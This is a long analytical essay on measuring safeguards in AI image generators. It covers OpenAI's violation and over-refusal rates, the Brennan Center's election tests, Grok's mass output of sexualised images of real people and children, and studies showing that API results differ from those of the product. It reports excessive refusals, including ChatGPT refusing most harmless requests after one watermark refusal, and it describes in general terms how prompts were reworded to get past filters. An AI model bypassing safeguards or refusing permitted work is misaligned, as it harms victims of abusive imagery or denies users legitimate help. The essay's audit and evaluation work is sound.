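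OpenAI publishes absolute rates, which Black Forest Labs did not do for FLUX.2, but it doesn't publish the number of prompts in each category. Judging from the percentages, it may have used 193 prompts for sexual requests, with one unsafe picture from Sunburst, two from Flare and four from Images 2.0. It may have used 282 prompts for political requests, with one, two and three unsafe pictures from the same models, respectively. If these guesses are right, the 95 percent confidence interval for Sunburst's rate of unsafe pictures on sexual requests extends to nearly 3 percent.

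The sets may be larger, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the models in the share of unsafe pictures shown, either overall or in any category. It gave each model the same prompts and used a McNemar test, which considers only the prompts on which two models had different outcomes. Sunburst, the newer model, had an overall rate a third lower than that of Images 2.0, but the test doesn't establish that Sunburst users see fewer unsafe pictures.

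OpenAI limits its findings to the fixed set of prompts and the configurations it tested. People who invent new approaches may get past the safeguards more often than those prompts did. Security researchers reported in October 2026 that they had bypassed the filters of recent OpenAI and Google image models, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026).

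### The cost in harmless requests

A system that refused everything would never show an unsafe picture, so a violation rate means little without the share of harmless requests refused. OpenAI doesn't give that share for Images 2.5, though it did for an earlier generator in its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025).

That generator was part of GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, so the chat model could refuse a request before generating an image. OpenAI compared the system with and without these refusals, leaving its other safeguards in place.

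| | Without chat refusals | With chat refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided unsafe output | 95.5% | 97.1% |
| Did not refuse a harmless request | 94.1% | 85.6% |

The chat refusals cut the share of unsafe results from 4.5 to 2.9 percent. They also raised the share of harmless requests refused from 5.9 to 14.4 percent.

Whether the chat refusals are worthwhile depends on how many requests are harmful. If 1,000 in 100,000 are, then at these rates the refusals would prevent 16 unsafe pictures and turn away about 8,400 more harmless requests, or more than 500 for each unsafe picture prevented. In practice, they would probably turn away fewer harmless requests, because tests of this kind tend to use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and most people don't make such requests. But the calculation shows why a company might loosen a filter even when the filter works.

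The comparison also measures only what chat refusals add to the other safeguards. If two filters mostly catch the same requests, removing either one has little effect, but the effect of removing both could be severe. Measuring each layer properly would require testing it alone as well as in combination. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) partly did this by defining one catch rate for the prompt layer and another for both layers together. The Images 2.5 card reports only the result for the whole system.

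### What only the developer can measure

OpenAI can switch off one safety layer and run the same prompts again, which outsiders can't do. It can also see what users ask for. OpenAI warns that its test prompts don't reflect how often such requests arise in normal use, and it doesn't publish the actual frequency.

The number of prohibited pictures a service produces depends heavily on how often people request them. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If one request in 10,000 was for a prohibited sexual picture and 0.52 percent of those succeeded, the service would produce about 2,100 such pictures a week. At one request in a million, it would produce about 20.

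The developer also knows how many attempts each person makes. At a success rate of 0.52 percent, someone who makes ten independent attempts has a 5 percent chance of getting at least one unsafe picture, and someone who makes 50 has a 23 percent chance. OpenAI could show which figure is closer to reality by publishing how many blocked requests a typical offender makes before losing an account.

Tests on live traffic also show how often a filter's alarms are correct. In November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects CSAM, with separate offline and online evaluations. The share of correct alarms can differ greatly between the two, even if the classifier's error rates are the same. Suppose a classifier catches 95 percent of prohibited pictures and wrongly flags one innocent picture in 1,000. If half the pictures in a test set are prohibited, 99.9 percent of its alarms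 would be correct. In live use, where perhaps one picture in 100,000 is prohibited, fewer than 1 percent would be. Only a company that sees the live pictures can tell which of these cases applies to its filter.

OpenAI has an interest in good results, and outsiders can't check its figures. A regulator or contractor with access to the separate layers could repeat the tests, much as Cinder tested unreleased versions of FLUX.2, and OpenAI wouldn't have to publish the prompts.

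### Settings for API customers

Businesses that use OpenAI's image models through the API have some control over moderation that ChatGPT users lack. *Why GPT Image 2 Production Safety Matters More Than Speed*, a guide for developers, describes a moderation setting that defaults to automatic, which customers can relax to reduce false alarms. The guide advises against relaxing it and recommends that businesses also screen their users' prompts with a separate OpenAI moderation model.

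The route to the model also differs. According to TrustList's *GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst* (2026), OpenAI serves the Sunburst version of Images 2.6 only through its image API endpoints, not its chat endpoints. A business that uses it this way has no chat model that might decline the request, though OpenAI may still check the request with its own language models.

In the Images 2.5 card, OpenAI doesn't separate ChatGPT results from API results or report any for the relaxed moderation setting. The 1.09 percent rate therefore may not apply to an app whose maker has relaxed the moderation. Direct comparisons of ChatGPT and the API could show how much such differences matter in practice.

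### The Brennan Center's election tests

Lawrence Norden leads the Brennan Center's work with American election officials on election security. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, he told Hendrix (2026) that misinformation has increasingly exposed those officials to threats of violence, and that AI is part of the problem. A picture of a poll worker destroying ballots can therefore endanger a person as well as mislead voters.

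The Center's wider study ran from February to August 2026. The researchers asked popular chatbots about common falsehoods, such as rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud, and tried to get AI tools to make images supporting false election claims. Ahmed, one of the researchers, reports that the chatbots consistently argued against the conspiracy theories.

Their image safeguards were much weaker. Norden and Harris (2026), in *The Second AI Election*, tested six popular models and concluded that people could easily get past the election safeguards. A company may train its chatbot to correct a false claim in text without stopping its image generator from illustrating the same claim. An auditor who tested only the text answers would have greatly overestimated the safeguards.

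In October the Center reran the spring image tests on six generators. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, found real safety improvements at only one company. They published on 22 October, less than two weeks before the midterm elections.

These results and OpenAI's rate of 0.35 percent for political requests can both be correct, even though they seem to conflict, if OpenAI and the outside researchers counted different things. OpenAI counts pictures that break its own policies. A researcher concerned about elections might count any realistic picture that supports a false claim, including one that a company's policy allows. For example, a picture of a long queue at an invented polling station shows no real person and no violence, but with a false caption it could persuade people not to vote.

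The tests also don't establish how much election misinformation the six generators produced. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports the October results alongside a count by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. By 26 October, NewsGuard had found 32 false claims about the midterms, which had appeared 432 times across 12 platforms. It doesn't attribute all of them to AI. A false claim can spread through text alone or through a genuine photograph with a false caption, so whether a generator will make a picture is only a small part of the risk.

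Labels on pictures may help after a generator has failed to refuse a request, but only if voters find them. OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata, a standard record of where a file came from, and embeds SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind. Ahmed reports that most of the chatbots in the Center's study could not recognise AI-generated pictures, sound or video, even their own. A voter who asked one of them whether a picture was real could have been falsely reassured.

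### What the October repeat adds

The provider of a hosted product can replace the model or adjust a filter overnight without telling anyone. If the Center had stopped testing after the spring, readers in October would have had to rely on results that might no longer have applied.

Even the announced changes come quickly. OpenAI released Images 2.0 on 21 April, Images 2.5 in September and Images 2.6 on 4 November, the day after the midterms. Someone who tested ChatGPT's pictures in early April and again in October would have tested two different models and missed Images 2.0. The latest model has its own system card, listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, so OpenAI's September figures describe an earlier model.

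Repeating the same tests makes it more likely that a change in the results reflects a change in the products. But an image generator's output varies by chance, so scores on a small test can change a lot even when the product has not. Suppose a tester sends 20 prompts to a product that fulfils 60 percent of such requests, and sends them again six months later. If each result is independent, the two scores will differ by at least 20 percentage points about one time in four. Sending each prompt several times in both rounds would make a real change easier to recognise.

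Reusing prompts also has a disadvantage. The Center published findings in August and September, so companies had time before October to block the requests they knew about. As with Cinder's tests of FLUX.2, new prompts of equal difficulty would show whether an improvement extends beyond the old ones.

A test should also include requests for harmless election pictures, such as an illustration for a leaflet on how to register to vote. Without them, a fall in the violation rate could mean either that the filter has become more accurate or that the generator refuses political requests more broadly.

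Scores may also worsen because a company deliberately relaxed its rules on political pictures, or because its model got better at drawing while the rules stayed the same. OpenAI noted in 2025 that GPT-4o could reliably put text into images, and in 2026 that Images 2.5 was realistic enough to make more convincing deepfakes without safeguards. An older generator might have garbled the words on a fake ballot, and a tester could have counted the unconvincing image as a safe result.

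### What a refusal hides

An outsider who gets no picture usually can't tell whether the language model refused the request, the monitor stopped it, or the system made a picture and then withheld it. The wording or timing of the refusal may offer a clue, but a provider can show the same message in every case.

Where the result should hold depends on what prevented the image. If a prompt filter stopped the request, the same filter would probably stop it in front of another model, as in Wang and colleagues' test. If the monitor withheld a finished picture, the model can make that picture, and an app with weaker checks might show it. If the model can't draw the subject, the result should carry over to every app that uses the same weights.

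When a score changes between two dates, outsiders also can't tell whether the company retrained the model or only tightened a filter. The difference matters because the company could undo a filter change in minutes. OpenAI's comparison of Images 2.5 with Images 2.0 has the same problem, because OpenAI doesn't say whether it ran the older model with its original safeguards or the current ones. OpenAI could separate the two effects by running the same prompts four times, testing each model with each set of safeguards.

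An outside tester can record the date, the product, the account type and the exact response to every request. Anyone who repeats the test can then check whether the product still behaves the same way, though if it doesn't, only the provider may know why.

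## Grok: mass misuse of a hosted service

OpenAI hosts its image models and blocks most sexual requests. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also hosts its chatbot, Grok, but for about two weeks at the turn of 2026, Grok's filters let through huge numbers of sexualised pictures of real people. Grok has a public account on X, the social network that xAI then owned. A user can mention the account under anybody's post and ask for a picture, which Grok publishes as a reply.

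### From the launch to the limits

On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature for altering real photographs, The Independent reports. Two days later, Elon Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini, made with Grok. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, that Grok's account then posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. Because the launch and Musk's post came so close together, these totals don't show how much of the increase came from the feature itself and how much from Musk promoting it.

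Complaints began almost at once. On 2 January the French government accused Grok of generating "clearly illegal" sexual content. Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) noted that some pictures of minors apparently broke xAI's use policy. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post from Grok's account that admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised an urgent fix. Anyone on X could still use the editing feature for another week.

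On 9 January (8 January in the New York Times's account), X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but subscribers could still use it to undress people in images. On 14 January, X announced that nobody could use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. It also promised to block such images where they are illegal, PBS reported.

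### The same chatbot on other access surfaces

These limits covered Grok's account on X, but not Grok's own app or website. Conger and colleagues found that after 14 January the account largely ignored requests for bikinis, though it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The app and website continued to make sexual content in private.

A reporter at The Verge tested Grok on photographs of himself. Grok removed his clothes for free in the app, on the website and in the chat interface on X, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. The website didn't require an account. Using his own photographs harmed nobody, but the result may hold only for men, since Grok may have stopped undressing women by then.

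Nine Reuters reporters also tried Grok after X announced the limits. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) says that Grok sometimes produced sexualized images even when the reporters warned that the person pictured did not consent. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* adds that Grok's public account was no longer producing such images in the same numbers. An auditor who tested only that account in late January could have concluded that xAI had mostly solved the problem.

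In June, WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). xAI then removed the links WIRED had found, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports. WIRED's finding shows that the site was still hosting the images, but not when people made them. A September report by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection is more direct evidence about the generator. It found that Grok was still generating banned content, according to Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026).

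### Three samples of what Grok posted

Outsiders could count the pictures because Grok's account published them. The best-known estimate comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images and used an OpenAI model to score each one for sexualised content, realism and apparent age. The model classified 12,995 as sexualised, which CCDH scaled up to an estimated 3,002,712 sexualised images in total, or about 190 a minute.

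The New York Times used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), written for AI Forensics, used Google's Gemini to classify images from a slightly earlier period.

| | CCDH | New York Times | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January | 25 December to 1 January |
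| Images posted in that period | 4.6 million | 4.4 million | No estimate |
| Images analysed | 20,000 | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | 20,000 |
| What counted | Anyone in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids | Sexualised images of women | Anyone in minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini |
| Share that counted | 65 percent | At least 41 percent | 53 percent |
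| Scaled total | About 3 million | At least 1.8 million | No estimate |

CCDH's two extra days account for little of the gap between 3 million and 1.8 million sexualised images. They added only about 200,000 images, so the gap would still be about a million even if all of them were sexualised.

The definitions matter more, because the New York Times counted only women, while CCDH also counted men and children. In Bouchaud's sample, women appeared in 81 percent of the images of people in minimal clothing. If the same share applied to CCDH's 3 million, about 2.4 million would show women. The remaining difference of 600,000 probably comes from the newspaper's more cautious method, which counted an image only if it passed both of the newspaper's models.

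Bouchaud's figures imply that 43 percent of the images showed women in minimal clothing, close to the newspaper's 41 percent. Most of his images predate the period the newspaper studied, so the match may be partly luck. TechSpot reports that another researcher put the share of sexualised images of any kind at 85 percent.

### Working out the error

The estimate of 3 million images has little sampling error. For a 65 percent share in a random sample of 20,000 images, the 95 percent margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images either way.

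Classification errors could change it by ten times as much. CCDH reported an F1 score of 95 percent for its classifier. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged images that are correct, with recall R, the share of true cases that the classifier finds:

**F1 = 2PR / (P + R)**

If false alarms and misses are equally common, they cancel out and the estimate doesn't change. If every error was a false alarm, P would be about 0.905 and the true total about 2.7 million. If every error was a miss, the total would be about 3.3 million. Any error in the 4.6 million figure would also change the estimate by the same proportion.

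The estimate for children is much less certain because it is based on far fewer images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* repeats the count of 101 images in the sample of 20,000, which was scaled up to 23,338 on X. Each image in the sample represents about 231 on X. The usual 95 percent margin for a count of 101 is 1.96 × √101, or about 20. That gives a range of 81 to 121 images in the sample, or roughly 19,000 to 28,000 on X.

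That range assumes that CCDH classified every image correctly. If it wrongly counted one in a thousand of the roughly 19,900 images that didn't show a sexualised child, about 20 of the 101 would be mistakes, and the estimate would fall by a fifth, to about 18,700. The same false-positive rate would account for only about seven of the 12,995 images and barely change the estimate of 3 million.

CCDH reduced this risk by having staff review the images that the model had flagged as likely to show a child and keep only those in which the person clearly appeared to be under 18, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days*. But the review couldn't catch images of children that the model had missed. If the model missed one in five, the true number of these images would be about 29,000.

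Bouchaud took a sample of the same size, checked by hand the images that Gemini had classified as showing someone aged 18 or under, and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal clothing. The difference between 30 images in this sample and 101 in the other is very unlikely to be due to chance. Grok's users may have made more such images in January, or the two teams may have judged age and sexual content differently. Either way, the range of 19,000 to 28,000 understates the uncertainty.

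*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to at least 23,000 CSAM images. The evidence doesn't support "at least", because CCDH's estimate of 23,338 is the middle of a range. It also doesn't establish that every image was CSAM, because CCDH's definition includes swimwear and the legal test differs between countries.

### What the samples could not measure

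CCDH didn't examine the prompts, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes, so it couldn't separate edited photographs from images Grok generated from scratch. It also didn't look at the source photographs or establish whether anyone had consented. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini, for example, would meet CCDH's definition of a sexualized image. The 3 million figure therefore isn't a count of NCII, though many of the images were probably abusive.

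Other evidence gives only a rough idea of how many of the images were non-consensual. According to Indicator, the AI detection company Copyleaks counted about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it was watching on 31 December, and called that figure conservative. CCDH's average for all sexualised images was 190 a minute. The true rate of non-consensual images could be anywhere between the two.

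CCDH also counted only images that Grok posted publicly on X, as MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) notes, and these could be a tiny part of the total. Musk said in January that people had made 5.5 billion images with Grok in 30 days. At that pace, they would have made about 2 billion in 11 days, and the 4.6 million that CCDH sampled from would be 0.2 percent of them. If 1 percent of the rest were sexualised, there would be 20 million more sexualised images. Nobody outside the company can check this, but the IWF did find that people had used the separate app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

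The 65 percent is also not a violation rate, because requests that Grok refused produced no pictures to sample. The share could be 65 percent whether Grok fulfilled every abusive request or one in ten. Such a sample estimates misuse exposure, which a tester's own prompts can't do.

### Why so many people did it

Users of X didn't need special hardware, skill or a helper on a forum. One sentence was enough.

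Users didn't have to look for a photograph either, because they could call on Grok in a reply to someone else's post. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, and 95 percent of them were replies. In 97.5 percent of those replies, the person calling on Grok was not the author of the original post. Only about a quarter of the 50,000 posts asked for images, so these figures describe how people use Grok in general and don't measure how many pictures were made without consent. Bouchaud also found teenagers who had asked Grok for harmless pictures of themselves, and other users then asked for sexual versions in the replies.

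The results appeared immediately and in public, where the person pictured and their followers could see them. Each one also showed other users what Grok would generate. Imran Ahmed, CCDH's chief executive, told the New York Times that earlier undressing tools never had such distribution, ease of use or integration with a large platform.

The newspaper cautiously estimated that Grok posted about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. Mr. Deepfakes, once among the largest forums for fake sexual images, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. These figures compare scale but not severity, because the forum's videos were sexual deepfakes, while many of Grok's pictures showed people in swimwear.

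All of this would have mattered less if Grok had refused the requests. Bouchaud describes requests so explicit that a basic input filter should have caught them. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the service had tens of millions of users. In the Reuters test, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama all refused similar requests, according to dev.ua.

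By a rough calculation, a filter could have cut CCDH's 3 million images to about 16,000. Those images imply at least 3 million requests, and OpenAI reported that 0.52 percent of sexual requests to its Sunburst model succeeded. The true number could be well above or below 16,000, because OpenAI used different prompts and a different definition of a violation, and many users would have stopped asking after a refusal.

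### What hosting made possible

X restricted the feature 11 days after launching it and tightened the rules five days later. Users didn't have to install anything for either change to take effect. xAI could have applied the same limits to its app and website.

Stopping new images did not remove the old ones. On 15 January, about 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample (29 percent) were still publicly available on X. Even after X removed a post, the image could remain at its own web address.

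A host can also give the police information about offenders. xAI reports AI-generated CSAM to NCMEC, but NCMEC has said that more than 90 percent of these reports lack the information needed to act, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*.

Outside counts of such images also depend on access to the platform. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh, of the research group AlgorithmWatch, says that X blocked the group's research into them. X had already sued CCDH in 2023 for collecting data from the platform. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

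### The company's position

SpaceX, which now owns both X and the former xAI, said in November 2026 that sexual content involving minors had "no place on X or in Grok". It blamed users who had deliberately broken its terms and worked to get around its safeguards, and said it had acted promptly to tighten those safeguards. It also said Grok's protections are designed to refuse any request for explicit images of minors or real people. In July, xAI had sued a user, accusing them of making CSAM with Grok.

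Some users surely tried to get around the safeguards, but that can't explain why Grok fulfilled the plain requests Bouchaud found, or why Reuters reporters succeeded after stating that nobody had consented. The company's promise also covers only "explicit" images, so it may leave out many of the swimwear pictures in CCDH's count.

### The official investigations

| Authority | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
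| Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | X's duties to protect users from illegal content | Opened on 12 January 2026; still open in October |
| European Commission | X's duties under the Digital Services Act | Opened on 26 January; still pending in early December |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | Use of personal data by X and xAI, and safeguards against harmful images | Opened on 3 February |
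| Attorney general of California | xAI's role in the sexual images | Announced in January |
| Attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia | Weak safeguards and misleading claims about safety | Sued SpaceX, X and the former xAI on 23 November |

The two states allege that the companies deliberately weakened Grok's safeguards to attract users, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). They are seeking penalties, the return of illegal profits and court orders to stop the practices. SpaceX had already estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in its IPO filings, Clubic reports.

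Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, within a week of Musk's post, but its powers don't cover every version of Grok. The Online Safety Act covers pictures that users share with one another, but generally not those a chatbot makes for one person without searching the web. Pornographic pictures are an exception, and a provider whose chatbot makes them must check users' ages. Ofcom (2026) therefore said in February that it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. In October it narrowed the case against X to illegal content, after X fixed an unrelated fault in its age checks, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

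The Commission must decide how far X is responsible for a chatbot built into its platform. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their own services. Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual reports, and had rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item" in one of them. She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough related to it.

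## Do test results carry over from an API to the product people use?

After xAI restricted Grok's account on X, the Grok app and website kept making sexual pictures, so a test of the account was a poor guide to the app. Testers run a similar risk when they use an API to judge a consumer product. They like APIs because a program can send thousands of requests and record every answer, while websites limit the rate of requests and may block automated visitors. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with its user. Researchers relied mainly on APIs in 96 percent of those studies.

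### The same questions by two routes

The largest comparison so far is *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, which a Stanford team (Wang, Baumann and colleagues) published in September 2026. The team sent identical text prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, through both the API and the ordinary website. The prompts came from nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) covering school subjects, common sense, factual knowledge, social bias and sycophancy. The team ran every prompt five times by each route between 6 March and 24 May 2026.

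Results from the two routes could differ for reasons other than the route itself. A company may send different customers to different versions of a model, so the team used one network and one subscription plan per company, and rotated the trials among several accounts. To prevent personalisation, they switched off memory, started each trial with a clean browser profile and opened a new chat for every prompt. They turned off web search and other tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini's website doesn't allow this, so they told Gemini not to search, using the same words on both routes. They also waited until every session was ready before submitting the prompt to all of them within seconds, to avoid a model update partway through a comparison.

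All seven systems were more accurate through the API than in the product, by 3.4 percentage points on average and by between 1.9 and 4.6 points individually. Repeated runs also agreed more often through the API, 96.9 percent of the time compared with 94.8 percent in the product.

These averages cover very different results. The website scored higher in seven of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark. The average gap was 0.3 points on a set of science questions and 11.9 on the sycophancy test. In that test, a model judged the same personal dispute twice, once as told by each side, and failed if it agreed with the teller both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 72.6 percent of the time through the API and 44.2 percent on the website. Safety testing would be less reliable if conduct generally changed more than knowledge between the API and the website, but the evidence for this is mixed. The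 social bias test also measures conduct, and its average gap was 2.2 points.

Even the ranking of two models can change between the API and the website. On social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored better than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8 percent versus 91.5 percent) but worse on the website (90.8 percent versus 93.9 percent).

Wang, Baumann and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the website. For five of the systems, they added a system prompt (the hidden instructions a company places before a user's message), using versions circulated online. This brought the agreement between repeated runs close to the websites' level, but it didn't close the accuracy gap. They report an average gap of 6.5 points without the added prompts and 6.4 with them. The individual results in the paper's appendix average 3.8 and 4.2 instead, but the gap doesn't close in either set of figures. Sometimes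 the added prompt made the match much worse. GPT 5.3 Instant scored 88.3 percent on a sentence-completion test through the plain API and 91.3 on the website, but 63.0 through the API with the prompt added. The circulated prompts may be incomplete or out of date.

Changing the API's randomness settings made no significant difference in any of eight trials, and changing how long the model reasons mattered in one of eight.

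The API score doesn't measure how the website behaves, whatever causes the gap between them. The companies don't disclose exactly which checkpoint their websites use, so some of the gap could come from different weights rather than from the systems around the model.

### A second study of ChatGPT

In August 2026, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues published a narrower audit, *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*. They put 401 questions from a social bias benchmark (BBQ) and a safety benchmark (SafetyBench) to GPT-5.3 Instant, both through the API and through ChatGPT without logging in. By each route, they asked every question three times with web search and three times without, and collected 4,812 answers.

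Without search, ChatGPT was 2.8 points less accurate than the API on BBQ and 2.6 points less accurate on SafetyBench. With search, ChatGPT was more accurate on SafetyBench, scoring 84.4 percent compared with the API's 80.6 percent.

Three identical runs didn't all give the same answer on up to 21 percent of questions. This randomness explains much of the disagreement between the API and ChatGPT. On BBQ without search, two API answers to the same question differed 9 percent of the time, two ChatGPT answers 10 percent, and an API answer and a ChatGPT answer 13 percent. Only four questions drew a refusal, and none was refused in all three runs, so a single refusal is weak evidence that a safeguard works.

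Both teams tested GPT-5.3 Instant on BBQ, the only overlap between the two studies, and their results disagree. The Stanford team found the website 2.5 points better than the API, while Encarnación and colleagues found it 2.8 points worse. The teams sampled different questions, and the second difference was just short of statistical significance, so chance may explain the disagreement. But the Stanford team also used business accounts while the other team stayed logged out, and ChatGPT may behave differently in those two settings.

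Both studies concern text, not images, and the share of quiz questions a model gets right isn't a violation rate. The studies are good evidence that switching between an API and the product can change a result, but they don't show how large the change would be for an image generator.

### Is the consumer product stricter?

A company might reasonably filter a public website more heavily than an API for developers. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, found some support for this when they sent 100 sensitive questions and statements to Gemini and ChatGPT in October 2025. GPT-4o, which judged the answers in pairs, rated 18 percent of each company's website answers as moderated, compared with 9 percent for Gemini's API and 13 percent for ChatGPT's. The ChatGPT gap is only five answers. A classifier that labelled each answer separately put the rates at 82 percent for the websites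 and 58 percent for the APIs. Both methods found more moderation on the websites, but their rates differ so much that a website rate from one can't be meaningfully compared with an API rate from the other.

Other behaviours also differ between APIs and websites, but not always in the same direction. Klem and Peters collected 57,000 answers from four chatbots and generally found more sycophancy on the websites. DeepSeek was a sharp exception on one measure, siding with both parties to the same dispute in 43 percent of cases on its website and 82.3 percent through its API. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports differences in both directions in how far models endorsed a pseudoscientific claim. GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web.

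Whether a model behaves worse through the API or in the chat interface can also change between generations of one product. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested two generations of ChatGPT in long conversations. On its scale of harmful behaviours, GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as in the chat interface. GPT-5 behaved worse in the chat interface, though the gap was smaller.

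### What an image product adds

Image products have further layers that text tests don't cover. A product may check uploads and finished pictures, as OpenAI does, and may also use a language model to rewrite the user's request before the image model receives it. An API may include all of these layers or only some.

Only one study appears to directly compare an image model's API with a consumer product. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's DALL-E 3 through its API and inside ChatGPT, using both harmful prompts and harmless ones written to look risky.

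| DALL-E 3 | API | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 57.2% | 76.3% |
| Harmful requests that ended safely (a refusal or a harmless picture) | 67.4% | 82.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 18.5% | 51.7% |

Harmful requests produced a harmful picture 32.6 percent of the time through the API and 17.5 percent of the time in ChatGPT. An audit of the API would have made ChatGPT look nearly twice as unsafe as it was, and would not have shown how many harmless requests ChatGPT refused.

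The gap between the API and ChatGPT depended heavily on the subject. For sexual content there was hardly any gap, as almost every harmful request ended safely through both, and the refusal rates for harmless requests were 34.0 and 36.5 percent. For private information about individuals, ChatGPT refused 93 percent of harmful requests and 88 percent of harmless ones, compared with 55 and 7.5 percent through the API. For self-harm, ChatGPT refused fewer harmful requests than the API did, 57.0 percent compared with 74.2 percent.

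Cheng and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT had the same filters with stricter settings, but stricter settings alone would not explain why it refused fewer requests about self-harm. Either the self-harm filter was looser in ChatGPT, or the chat model changed something between the prompt and the image. The team tested only 100 prompts per subject in ChatGPT, but chance would not usually produce a gap as large as 17 points.

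The researchers also added a sentence to every prompt asking DALL-E 3 not to rewrite it. Ordinary users don't do this, and it could have affected the chat model's answers. Rewriting can greatly change how often prompts are refused. When the researchers had another language model reword harmless prompts about illegal activities, ChatGPT's refusal rate fell from 74 percent to 3 percent, but only 44 percent of the reworded prompts kept their meaning. OpenAI has since replaced its image model several times, so none of these rates describes its current products.

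For editing, the best evidence compares an API with a local copy. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) paired 660 pictures with nine instructions each and sent all 5,940 combinations to four systems, including Alibaba's editing API and a local copy of the open-weight Qwen model it is based on. The local copy returned an edited picture every time. The API blocked 11.8 percent of the requests that involved an unsafe picture, including 62 percent of those with a sexual picture. Sexual pictures accounted for nearly half of those blocks. The API's results on sexual pictures therefore do not carry over to the local copy.

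Yang and colleagues recorded only whether a system returned a picture, so the local copy's 100 percent doesn't measure how often its pictures were harmful.

Their results for Google's and OpenAI's APIs help separate two of the layers. Google's blocked 87.1 percent of edits with a harmful instruction and OpenAI's blocked 81.6 percent, but they blocked only 24.2 and 22.4 percent of neutral edits, such as a change of brightness, to an unsafe picture. An upload check for unsafe pictures won't flag the ordinary photographs people use for nudification, so the protection has to come from the check on the instruction, the check on the result or the model itself. Alibaba's API allowed 97.9 percent of harmful instructions when the picture was safe. Those instructions were general and didn't ask to undress anybody, so this figure doesn't show how often the API would allow nudification.

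Earlier messages in a chat can also affect test results. In *The Violation State*, DeVilling (2026) opened 30 ChatGPT chats by asking it to remove a watermark from a photograph. ChatGPT refused, and then also refused 116 of 120 harmless requests in the same chats, such as for pictures of kitchens and coffee cups. In ten chats without the watermark request, it refused none of 40. This was one person's test of one product on one day in November 2025, but the effect was large. A tester who works through a list of prohibited requests in a single chat could record a very low violation rate mostly because of the first refusal.

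### When two violation rates are comparable

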